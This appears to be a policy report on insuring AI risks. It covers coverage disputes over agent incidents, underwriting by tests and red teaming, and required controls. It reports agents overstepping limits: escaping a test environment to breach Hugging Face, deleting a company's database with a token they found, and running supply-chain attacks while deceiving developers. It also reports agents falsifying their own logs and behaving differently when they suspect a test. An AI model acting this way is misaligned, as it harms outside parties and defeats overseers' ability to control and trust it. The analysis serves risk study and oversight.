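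*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions to build a strong AI insurance market in the United States. Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption and is less concerned with catastrophes. That goal can conflict with Trout's. Cheap federal protection would make insurers and their customers more confident about using AI, but it would also hide the cost of the riskiest models from the companies that build them. A backstop that charges developers according to their risk would keep that cost visible, provided somebody can measure the risk.

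## Whether an AI agent's unauthorised act is an insured event

An insurer, mutual or government that agrees to pay for AI losses has to say which events trigger payment. Liability insurance mostly covers accidents and mistakes. The loss has to be a matter of chance from the buyer's point of view, a requirement insurers call fortuity. An AI agent's act can be hard to classify, because the agent may take many purposeful steps towards something harmful that nobody at the company asked for. Insurers and policyholders disagree about whether that is an accident, and a real case arose in July 2026.

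### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Pasmore, a cyber insurance underwriter, writes in *When an AI model went rogue* (2026) that OpenAI had switched off many of the models' safety restrictions to measure their full ability. The models, acting as agents, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Hugging Face reported a breach by an unknown attacker on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the breach came from its own test.

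Rosanes, citing an investigation by the independent AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Pasmore, writing a month before OpenAI published its full technical report, doubted this and thought they had simply taken the easiest path to a higher score, but in both accounts no person directed the attack.

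Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has disclosed an insurance claim, and the wording of their policies is not public. The analysis below therefore relies on how lawyers and brokers read typical policies.

### The victim's cyber policy

Stewarts, a UK disputes law firm, writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that cyber policies typically respond to unauthorised access, malicious code or denial-of-service attacks, "regardless of who or what the perpetrator is". Rosanes, by contrast, writes that most current wordings require a human intruder, or malicious code that a human deployed. Neither quotes a policy, and each may be right about some policies.

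The agents used stolen credentials, so a policy that says only "unauthorised access" should cover Hugging Face's costs. A policy that defines an attack as a person's malicious act would make it harder for Hugging Face to claim. Garlick's *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said there was no malicious intent. One of his employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An insurer whose policy required malice could cite both statements to dispute the claim. Hugging Face could answer that someone who breaks into a school to copy the exam answers is still a burglar, even if he damages nothing.

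An attack like this can also hurt the victim's customers. If Hugging Face had gone offline for a week, a firm that depended on it would have needed contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost when a supplier's systems fail. Stewarts thinks this cover would have to be broadly drafted to apply.

### The developer's cyber policy

OpenAI had losses of its own. The agents also got into its internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, according to Axios. Cyber insurance normally pays to investigate a breach like that. The insurer might object that OpenAI started the agents and gave them access to its computers. OpenAI would reply that it gave them access only to a test environment.

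Liability to Hugging Face is harder to claim for. Stewarts says an operator's cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack its agent launches on someone else, unless the policy covers "system failure" and the facts meet the definition. Policies generally use that term for an unplanned outage of the buyer's own computers that was not caused by an attack. A developer could argue that the barriers around the test were part of its computer system and failed. The insurer would say that nothing stopped working. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* supports the insurer, since it describes an agent that did not malfunction and took the most efficient route to its objective. The damage was also on another company's servers.

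The insurer has the better argument here. A developer that wants its cyber policy to cover this should ask the insurer to list failure to stop an attack from leaving the developer's own network as a trigger.

### Errors and omissions: the human mistake behind the act

Tech E&O insurance covers liability for a "wrongful act", usually a negligent act, error or omission in the insured's products or services. Stewarts explains that the claimant must show that the operator's act or omission fell short of what others could reasonably expect of it. Alleging that an agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough unless the claimant also alleges that the operator was careless in preventing the breach, limiting it or dealing with it afterwards.

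If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could draw much of its evidence from OpenAI's own technical report, as described by Axios. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, and it concedes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A lawyer would plead each of these as carelessness, which errors and omissions (E&O) policies insure.

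The insurer has two good objections. The first is that E&O insurance covers work done for customers, and OpenAI was not serving any customer when it tested its own models. A developer can deal with this by having the policy define its services to include research, testing and internal use of models. The second is that claims-made policies often exclude claims arising from circumstances the buyer knew about before the policy began. If a developer in OpenAI's position had renewed its policy on 1 July, the two sides would be arguing about the alert of 27 June. This objection is harder to negotiate away, because insurers don't want to cover a problem the buyer has already found.

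### General liability and the Meta ruling

General liability policies usually cover injury or damage from an accident, or "occurrence", only if it was "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured", according to wording quoted in Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*. Hugging Face's claim would probably fail whether or not the breach was an accident, because the standard US form covers damage to tangible property and defines that to exclude electronic data. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital, and a patient had died because doctors could not open her records, the developer's general liability insurer would have to decide whether the death was an accident.

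No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent's unauthorised act is an insured event. The nearest decision, Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), is about social media. Insurers asked for a declaration that they did not have to pay for Meta's defence against several thousand lawsuits over harm to children. The plaintiffs in those lawsuits included individuals, school districts and 43 states. The court applied California law and ruled for the insurers.

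The Delaware court applied a two-step test, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026). The court first asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct. They did not, because they alleged that Meta had chosen its platforms' features to maximise the time users spent on them. The court then asked whether the lawsuits alleged an "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have caused the harm. Meta argued that the harm itself was unforeseen, but the court held that addiction was a foreseeable result of designing a platform to hold children's attention.

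In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta argued that this proved its conduct could have been accidental. Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) rejected the argument. Judge Sheldon Rennie wrote that under California law a company may be liable for negligence without triggering insurance for accidents. He also held that an insurer's duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurer knew when the company asked for a defence, so a later verdict could not change it. An AI developer could therefore lose a negligence case without its general liability insurer owing it anything. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

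An insurer could apply the same reasoning to an agent. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* predicts that insurers will argue there is no occurrence when a company intentionally deployed the AI that caused the injury. OpenAI deliberately ran its test, removed safety restrictions, and asked the models to hack.

A developer still has a better argument at the second step than Meta had. According to Simpson Thacher, the Delaware court gave weight to the company's "undeniable, high-level motive". The harm alleged against Meta came from achieving its aim of getting children to spend more time on its platforms. OpenAI's aim was to measure its models inside a closed environment, and the attack on Hugging Face defeated that aim. The ruling is more dangerous for a developer in a case like the one Adam Raine's parents brought, because they say the chatbot's design fostered dependency. Developers can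 expect more such claims, since suing over design also helps plaintiffs get round Section 230, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* points out in Meta's case.

Some lawyers have criticised the ruling. Barnes & Thornburg notes that most courts treat an intentional act as an occurrence if its result was unexpected and unintended, and doubts that designing software should be treated differently from designing any other product. A carmaker designs its brakes deliberately, but people still call a brake failure an accident. A lawyer quoted on the website of the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) said that the Delaware approach would undo many earlier coverage decisions. He added that the court had decided only what an accident is and had not considered exclusions for intentional conduct.

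### Whose state of mind counts

Those exclusions apply to injury that the insured "expected or intended". This test can be harder for insurers to meet than the Delaware one. Reed Smith's *Strategies to Defeat an Insurer's Expected or Intended Defense* cites a 1996 California decision that made the insurer prove that the insured "actually did expect" injury. Proving that a company expected an injury is much harder than proving that it should have foreseen one.

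When an AI agent acts, the parties first have to settle whose expectations matter. Stewarts argues that, as a starting point, an agent's conduct should not be treated as the company's intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a state of a human mind. Courts have often decided which people's acts count as a company's own, but they have not yet decided whether software's acts do.

The closest human comparison is an employee who does harm on purpose. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that a building firm's careless hiring and supervision could be an accident from the firm's standpoint, even though its worker had deliberately sexually abused a pupil at a school where the firm was working. If courts treat agents the same way, they will decide whether there was an accident from the developer's standpoint by looking at what its staff knew and decided. What people at the company expected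 would still matter if an insurer argued that an agent, unlike an employee, has no will of its own and is only the developer's tool, because a tool has no intentions for a court to examine.

The insurer still has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. In June the on-call staff at OpenAI knew about the alert, but the board may not have. If the policy doesn't specify this, the insurer will say that the company knew whatever the on-call staff knew. A developer's lawyers should ask for wording that counts only the knowledge of a few named officers. Insurers have reason to resist a very short list, because it would reward a company whose engineers do not report problems upwards.

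### Whether earlier incidents make the next one expected

Developers can no longer easily claim that it is unheard of for agents to exceed their permissions. In May 2026 METR documented 44 misalignment incidents at the major developers, including escapes from test environments, according to Rosanes. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that models had granted themselves permissions and, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, warned that agents may act in ways "contrary to the user's actual intent". A liability insurer could quote that warning in court.

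An insurer would struggle to prove that the insured actually expected the July attack. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and staff had seen agents break rules during testing. But no public evidence shows that anyone expected the agents to attack Hugging Face or any other outside company.

The next incident is harder to judge, because a company can expect a type of event without expecting any particular one. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a year, one task in 5,000 goes beyond the agent's permissions, and one in 100 of those breaches harms an outsider. The developer should expect 20 breaches a year, but a harmful one only about once every five years. If it runs ten times as many tasks, it should expect two harmful breaches a year. An insurer could call those a running cost of the business rather than accidents. The developer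 could reply that a delivery company also knows some of its vans will crash each year, and motor insurers still treat each crash as an accident and charge for the risk.

A delivery company can't argue that a crash was unexpected if it sent out the van after a mechanic had told it the brakes had failed. Similarly, an AI developer's claim depends on what it did after the last incident. If it stopped the work, repaired the fault and recorded why it believed the repair would hold, it can argue that it didn't expect a repetition. If it carried on with the same set-up, the insurer has a much better case for refusing the claim.

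### Directors and officers

D&O insurance also depends on a "wrongful act", but one committed by the people who run the company, such as a breach of duty or a misleading statement, and it does not require an accident. After an incident like the one in July, shareholders might claim that the directors failed to manage the risk or misled investors about it, and Stewarts expects D&O policies to cover some such claims. According to National Law Review, boards that did not demand adequate AI governance could face derivative claims, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

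The agent's purpose hardly matters in a directors' and officers' (D&O) claim, because the directors are not accused of hacking. The dispute would be over the exclusion for fraud and deliberate lawbreaking. An insurer might argue that directors were dishonest if they knew about the warning signs and still praised the company's safeguards in public. Many D&O policies apply that exclusion only after a final court judgment against the director, so the insurer would have to pay defence costs in the meantime. A policy with an absolute AI exclusion might pay nothing.

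Coverage for investigations is less certain. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, Axios reported. D&O policies differ on whether a subpoena to the company is a "claim", and some pay for investigations of individual managers but not of the company.

### PocketOS: a loss without an intruder

Three months before the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent deleted a company's data without breaking into any system. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, wrote on 25 April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's entire production database in about nine seconds. The agent was made by the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS, which later recovered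 the data.

PocketOS had chosen to use the agent, and the access token it used was valid. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) concludes that a cyber policy might not be triggered, because cyber policies are written on the assumption that there is an intruder, and there was none. So a cyber policy may pay Hugging Face, which a stranger's agents attacked, but not PocketOS, whose own agent did the damage.

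PocketOS could still argue that having a working token did not give the agent permission to use it. According to Botcrawl, the agent ran into a credential problem, searched files unrelated to its task, found the token and used it. The outcome would depend on whether PocketOS's policy defines "unauthorised" by what the credential allowed or by what the company permitted.

PocketOS could also rely on the outage. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) says that cyber cover may still apply when an autonomous system causes a recognised event such as a network interruption. The "system failure" trigger, which was of little help to OpenAI, suits PocketOS better because its own systems went down. The insurer could still argue that the database did not fail, because it carried out the deletion command as instructed.

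Frontier developers have an interest in how such claims turn out, because a customer whose cyber insurer refuses to pay has more reason to sue the companies behind the agent. According to a report led by AIUC and described in Insurance Business, the customer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer misconfigured the agent. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. His hosting provider's interface let a single command wipe the live data and the backups without confirmation. That would help Anthropic in a lawsuit, but Anthropic would still have to pay lawyers, and its E&O policy should cover those costs.

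### Wording that would settle the matter

Some insurers already offer cover for agents' unauthorised acts. ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, has bought a policy that includes "unauthorized actions", according to Barnes & Thornburg, and Cowbell's planned policy would cover a tool that exceeds its authority. This wording helps, but it does not specify who gives the authority or how to prove its limits.

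A clause for a frontier developer could cover loss from any act of an insured agent that exceeded its recorded authority and that no responsible officer directed. It could apply whether or not a person was behind the act, and whether or not the agent was pursuing its assigned task, which would remove the arguments about human hackers, malice and malfunction. Both the Hugging Face attack and the PocketOS deletion look like insured events under this clause, but several of its terms need definitions.

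The definition of "insured agent" has to include unreleased models and models running in tests with their safeguards off. Axios reports that an internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion, so a policy limited to released products would not have covered it.

"Authority" is the hardest term to define, because an agent's technical permissions, its written instructions and its operator's intentions can all differ. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that an agent's instructions should include things it must not do as well as an objective. If a company tells an agent only to fix a fault, the insurer can argue that every step towards fixing it was authorised, so the clause would not apply. A fair definition might treat an act as unauthorised if it broke a written prohibition or used access that nobody had granted for that task.

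The clause must also list the officers whose knowledge counts. It could provide that earlier incidents make a new one expected only if those officers knew of the same fault and did not fix it. It must also specify whether hundreds of agents acting together cause one loss or many, which affects how much the policy pays.

It could be hard to prove that an agent's act was unauthorised. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that when an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. The problem was worse at OpenAI, where agents spent days developing tools to falsify their own activity logs, according to Rosanes. A policy that makes the developer prove the limits of an agent's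 authority should therefore require logs that the agent cannot alter, and specify who bears the loss if they are missing.

Even a well-drafted clause would not cover bad decisions that an agent was authorised to make. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $1 million on parts, and it spends $900,000 on the wrong ones. The agent stayed within its authority, so the clause would not apply. Morgan Lewis thinks such a loss may look more like an operational or professional liability loss than a cyber event. If the company sues the developer, the developer would have to claim on its E&O policy. If the company bears the loss itself, it would need a performance policy of the kind Munich Re sells.

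## What technical tests can tell an underwriter

An insurer that covers an agent's unauthorised acts still has to estimate how often they will happen. Insurers have almost no past AI claims to work from, so supporters of technical underwriting would rely on tests instead. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit" of the technology. But a test records what a system did on tasks the tester chose, while the policy covers a year of use by customers and sometimes by criminals.

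### From questionnaire to retest

Trout and colleagues describe how an underwriter should examine an AI agent. Some sellers, such as Testudo, do much less than they recommend.

The underwriter starts with a questionnaire about whether customers or only staff use the agent, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and how open-ended its tasks are. Other questions cover who manages AI risk at the company and what that person knows. One suggested check is whether they can explain the "rule of two", that an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, accessing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes inside the company. The rule guards against data theft through planted instructions.

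Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Nearly half of the Lloyd's Market Association members in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so the gap is at best weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

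An underwriter can then review version histories, filter settings, the agent's access permissions, pre-release test logs, and records of incidents and near misses. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026), submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, because it may not reflect the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of what the agent did, such as the tools it called and the approvals it received.

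The underwriter then looks at tests of the system itself. For an airline's customer-service agent that can issue refunds, they might include:

- A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks that allows comparison with other systems. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing one deployment.
- A performance evaluation, which gives the agent typical refund requests and counts the mistakes.
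- Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by talking it into refunding a flight nobody booked. They should persist for many messages, because a refusal that holds at first often weakens by the tenth attempt.
- Chaos testing, which feeds the agent false flight data from another system to see whether it notices.

Trout and colleagues want someone to combine such results into one score. They cite the Insurance Services Office, which scores communities' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5. Property insurers charge less where the score is high. But that schedule descends from one published in 1915, so insurers have had a century to compare scores with fires, and they would have no such record for a new AI score.

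The last step is to test again. Trout and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, in which hired hackers regularly try to break into a company's systems. How much these tests can find depends on the access the applicant gives the testers, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward openness.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate involves

AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance, puts much of this process into one certificate. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most call for a safeguard, a policy or a record, such as limits on which tools an agent may use. Six call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. These tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, risks the customer has defined, hallucinations, and unsafe use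 of tools.

| Part of the process | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of policies, safeguards and records | An outside auditor accredited for AIUC-1 | Yearly |
| Technical tests of the agent | AIUC | At least every three months |
| Decision to issue the certificate | AIUC | After reviewing the audit and tests |
| Revision of the standard | AIUC | Quarterly |

Schellman was the first auditor authorised for AIUC's certificate, and BSI also audits companies' operational controls for it. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

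AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its team also helps applicants fix gaps before the tests. AIUC has some reason to be strict, because insurers will stop using an agent whose certified customers produce large claims. But underwriting agents usually earn commission when they sell a policy, while the insurers that back them pay most of the claims, which arrive later. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should inform judgment without replacing it. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

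AIUC-1 has a stronger claim to be a technical standard than its main rivals. In Trout and colleagues' comparison, ISO 42001, an international management standard for AI, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, while AIUC-1 requires an agent to meet specified benchmarks. AIUC's staff made the comparison, and the other co-authors took no position on AIUC-1's merits relative to other standards.

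AIUC-1 applies to an identified agent in a particular setting and has no controls for companies that supply the underlying model, so its certificate is poorly suited to frontier developers. Under its provisions on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a company need only "implement or document" guardrails. OpenAI or Anthropic could certify a customer-service product built on its own model, but the certificate would show little about what the same model does for millions of other users.

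### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three." If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

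An agent with a perfect test result could therefore still fail 10,000 times a year if it handles 10 million tasks. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
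| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, an agent that handles one version will probably handle the others. In the extreme case, where all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. The bound also depends on how accurately the results are marked. If the marking program misses half of the failures, the upper bound after 3,000 tests with no recorded failures is 1 in 500.

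An insurer can afford 10,000 failures if they cost $50 each, or $500,000 in total. But the bound covers only the number of failures, not their cost, and one of the 10,000 might be a conversation that ends in a death. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful-death suits over AI could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. A single $10 million settlement would cost 20 times as much as all the other failures combined.

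Red teaming has been suggested as a way to estimate how bad a failure can get. If testers make a sustained effort and still cannot get an agent to leak customer data, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses. The strength of this evidence depends on the testers' skill, and another team with more time might succeed.

The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose the agent passed 3,000 tests in English, but 1% of its real tasks, or 100,000 a year, are in untested languages. If the agent fails on 5% of those, it adds 5,000 failures a year that the bound does not account for. The same problem arises when a company changes how it uses the agent during the policy year.

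Deliberate attacks also invalidate the calculation, because ordinary users come across an agent's weak points by chance, while an attacker searches for one and uses it repeatedly. An agent that fails on only one hostile prompt in a million is still unsafe against a criminal who has found that prompt. For some attacks, an underwriter can learn more from the system's design than from its test results. Trout and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, which keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads. Unlike filters that look for suspicious text, this separation guarantees protection against certain prompt injections.

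### How much the result depends on the test

On 28 September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which OpenAI's models could carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The models worked on a security exercise in a simulation, and the software they attacked was outside the exercise's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

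An underwriter who had examined GPT-5.6 Sol and assumed that its successor would behave similarly would have misjudged the successor's attack rate by a factor of more than four. The zero for GPT-5.5 offers only limited reassurance. If AISI had run the test 50 times, a result of zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%, about what it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that OpenAI uses to block this activity. If the classifiers stop 99% of such attacks, a 29.2% rate falls to about 0.3%, and if they stop 90%, it falls to about 3%. Even these lower rates are per run of a scenario that gave the model an opportunity to attack, which most office tasks do not.

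Astra completed attacks only occasionally after AISI reworded the instructions to confine the exercise to certain local systems. Astra often asked permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the test may overstate the risk in a company where people answer such requests, but it may be fairly accurate for a company where nobody is watching.

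AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently after noticing signs that its surroundings are not real. It might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it thinks somebody is assessing it. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judged it "possible" that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

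If a model can tell tests from real work, 3 million clean tests show an underwriter only how it behaves in tests, and repeating them every quarter does not change that. This is worse than a small sample, which more testing could fix. Records of real use would partly help. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get these from model providers, including which tools an agent calls and how often the provider's safeguards block a request. That works for an insurer of the provider's customers. When the insured is the frontier developer itself, the insurer has to trust the developer's records or pay somebody to check them.

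Test results can go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

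Here too, some test conditions helped the models and others may have held them back. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that made the break-in easier: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, one Windows protection was disabled, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That help matters a great deal for a developer, because criminals who misuse a model would be steering it.

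The test also shows how much it costs to run long agent tasks repeatedly. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to show that it can break in and puts its success rate above roughly 78% with 95% confidence. To establish that something almost never happens, an underwriter would need thousands of runs. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and nobody is likely to pay that for every new version.

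Testing with safeguards off carries its own risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. Anthropic's models reached three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. An insurer that asks a frontier developer for more such tests should also ask how the developer contains them. AISI itself announced changes to its evaluation security on 1 October.

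### The case for frequent retesting

Supporters of technical underwriting can accept most of this and still argue that claims data would be worse. A claim paid in 2028 may concern a model released in 2025 that nobody uses any more. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, the rate Trout and colleagues cite, it grows eightfold over a one-year policy and about 1.7 times between quarterly tests. Quarterly testing leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than annual renewal, and relying on old claims would leave the largest gap.

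AIUC would also have companies reassess a system whenever something important about it changes, such as the underlying model, the safety settings, or the agent's tools and permissions, or when a new capability is identified. A company would retest only the parts that the change affects. This suits a retailer that switches models twice a year better than a frontier developer, which may have several versions in training at once and use some of them internally before release.

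Tests can also reveal differences between companies that claims averages hide. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several frontier models of similar age and ability. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers had put different safeguards in place. An insurer could not have distinguished those developers using past copyright claims. Comparing developers is the most convincing use of tests, because a ranking can be right even when every absolute rate is wrong, provided the test conditions distort every system's results in a similar way. AISI's supply-chain results may not meet that condition, because newer models could be better at noticing simulations.

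Supporters most often cite cyber insurance as a precedent. Early cyber policies relied on questionnaires and one-off audits that soon went out of date, and insurers later began scanning customers' systems continuously. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers had an average loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 29%, more than 20 percentage points below the market. They also report that the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware, and infer that careful selection and loss prevention worked.

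The inference is weaker than it sounds, because sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees that the top quarter looks good, and some of them will have been lucky. A low ratio can also mean high prices. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers reduce harm, but say pricing alone cannot explain such large differences. They cite a survey of German businesses in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms, against 250% across the economy. Firms that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of insurers' requirements. Neither comparison separates the effect of penetration testing from that of everything else insurers did.

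Penetration testing also has an advantage over AI red-teaming because a company can fix a vulnerability that a tester finds in its network and confirm that the fix worked. If a red team finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the developer can train the model to refuse it, but a slightly different prompt may still work.

### Matching claims to earlier scores

Insurers could settle much of the argument by publishing claims alongside the scores the same systems received before the policy began. If systems with good scores produced fewer and smaller claims for the same amount of use, insurers should use test scores in underwriting and in setting premiums. If they produced as many claims as the others, the tests would be measuring the wrong things.

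AIUC and its insurers are well placed to do this, since AIUC tests agents every quarter and the insurers receive the claims. But they would need many customers. Suppose the true annual chance of a claim is 2% for high-scoring agents and 4% for low-scoring ones. With 200 agents in each group, the insurer would expect four claims from the high-scoring group and eight from the low-scoring group, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need more than 1,100 agents in each group.

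Insurers' own decisions make it harder to compare test scores with claims. An insurer that rejects the worst scorers never sees their claims, and one that makes the others fix their faults changes the result it is trying to measure. Pooling data between insurers would give them more claims to study. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database and note that public ones rarely include what an incident cost. Insurers usually keep claims data private for commercial advantage, but the same researchers argue that AI claims data lose their value so quickly that keeping them private brings little benefit.

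Car insurance is a successful example of matching test results to real-world harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from the 2010 to 2016 model years than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the fall to design changes that the ratings prompted. That took 15 years, and the cars stayed on the road long enough for crash records to accumulate.

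No such comparison is possible for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and each has few large claims. They could supply more limited evidence. Before a release, testers would record how often the model attempted unrequested attacks in simulation. Afterwards, an independent reviewer would count the same behaviour per million real tasks in the developer's logs. If the models that did worst in testing also did worst in use over several releases, an underwriter would have grounds to trust the next test. This check would cover only behaviour that testers already know to look for, and AISI describes spotting new kinds of failure as an "urgent and open technical question".

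## Required controls, signed statements and the loss of cover

A test shows how a system behaved on the day of the test. To keep the system in that condition for the rest of the year, insurers ask the buyer to promise certain controls, such as having a person approve an agent's payments. Brokers and insurers say in Hindustan Times that conditions like these could help to police AI. But the buyer can lose its cover if a promise is false or outdated.

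### Controls and the records that prove them

No public document appears to show which controls OpenAI's or Anthropic's insurers require. The table is based mostly on what Trout and colleagues think underwriters should ask companies that use AI agents. Its last row comes from the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Control | What the buyer promises | Records that prove it |
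|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person approves payments, deletions and other consequential actions | Approval logs, and how often people override the agent |
| Access limits | An agent has only the permissions its task needs | Permission settings, and how often staff replace access keys |
| Logging | The company keeps inputs, outputs and tool calls | Complete logs that the agent cannot alter |
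| Monitoring | Staff look for unusual behaviour and act on it | Alerts, responses, and how often filters block requests |
| Change control | Staff can trace and reverse each new version | Version history, and evidence that reversing a change works |
| Incident plan | Staff know who stops the agent and who tells customers | The plan, and logs of incidents and near misses |
| Board oversight | Directors receive safety reports and see that staff fix problems | Committee papers and minutes |

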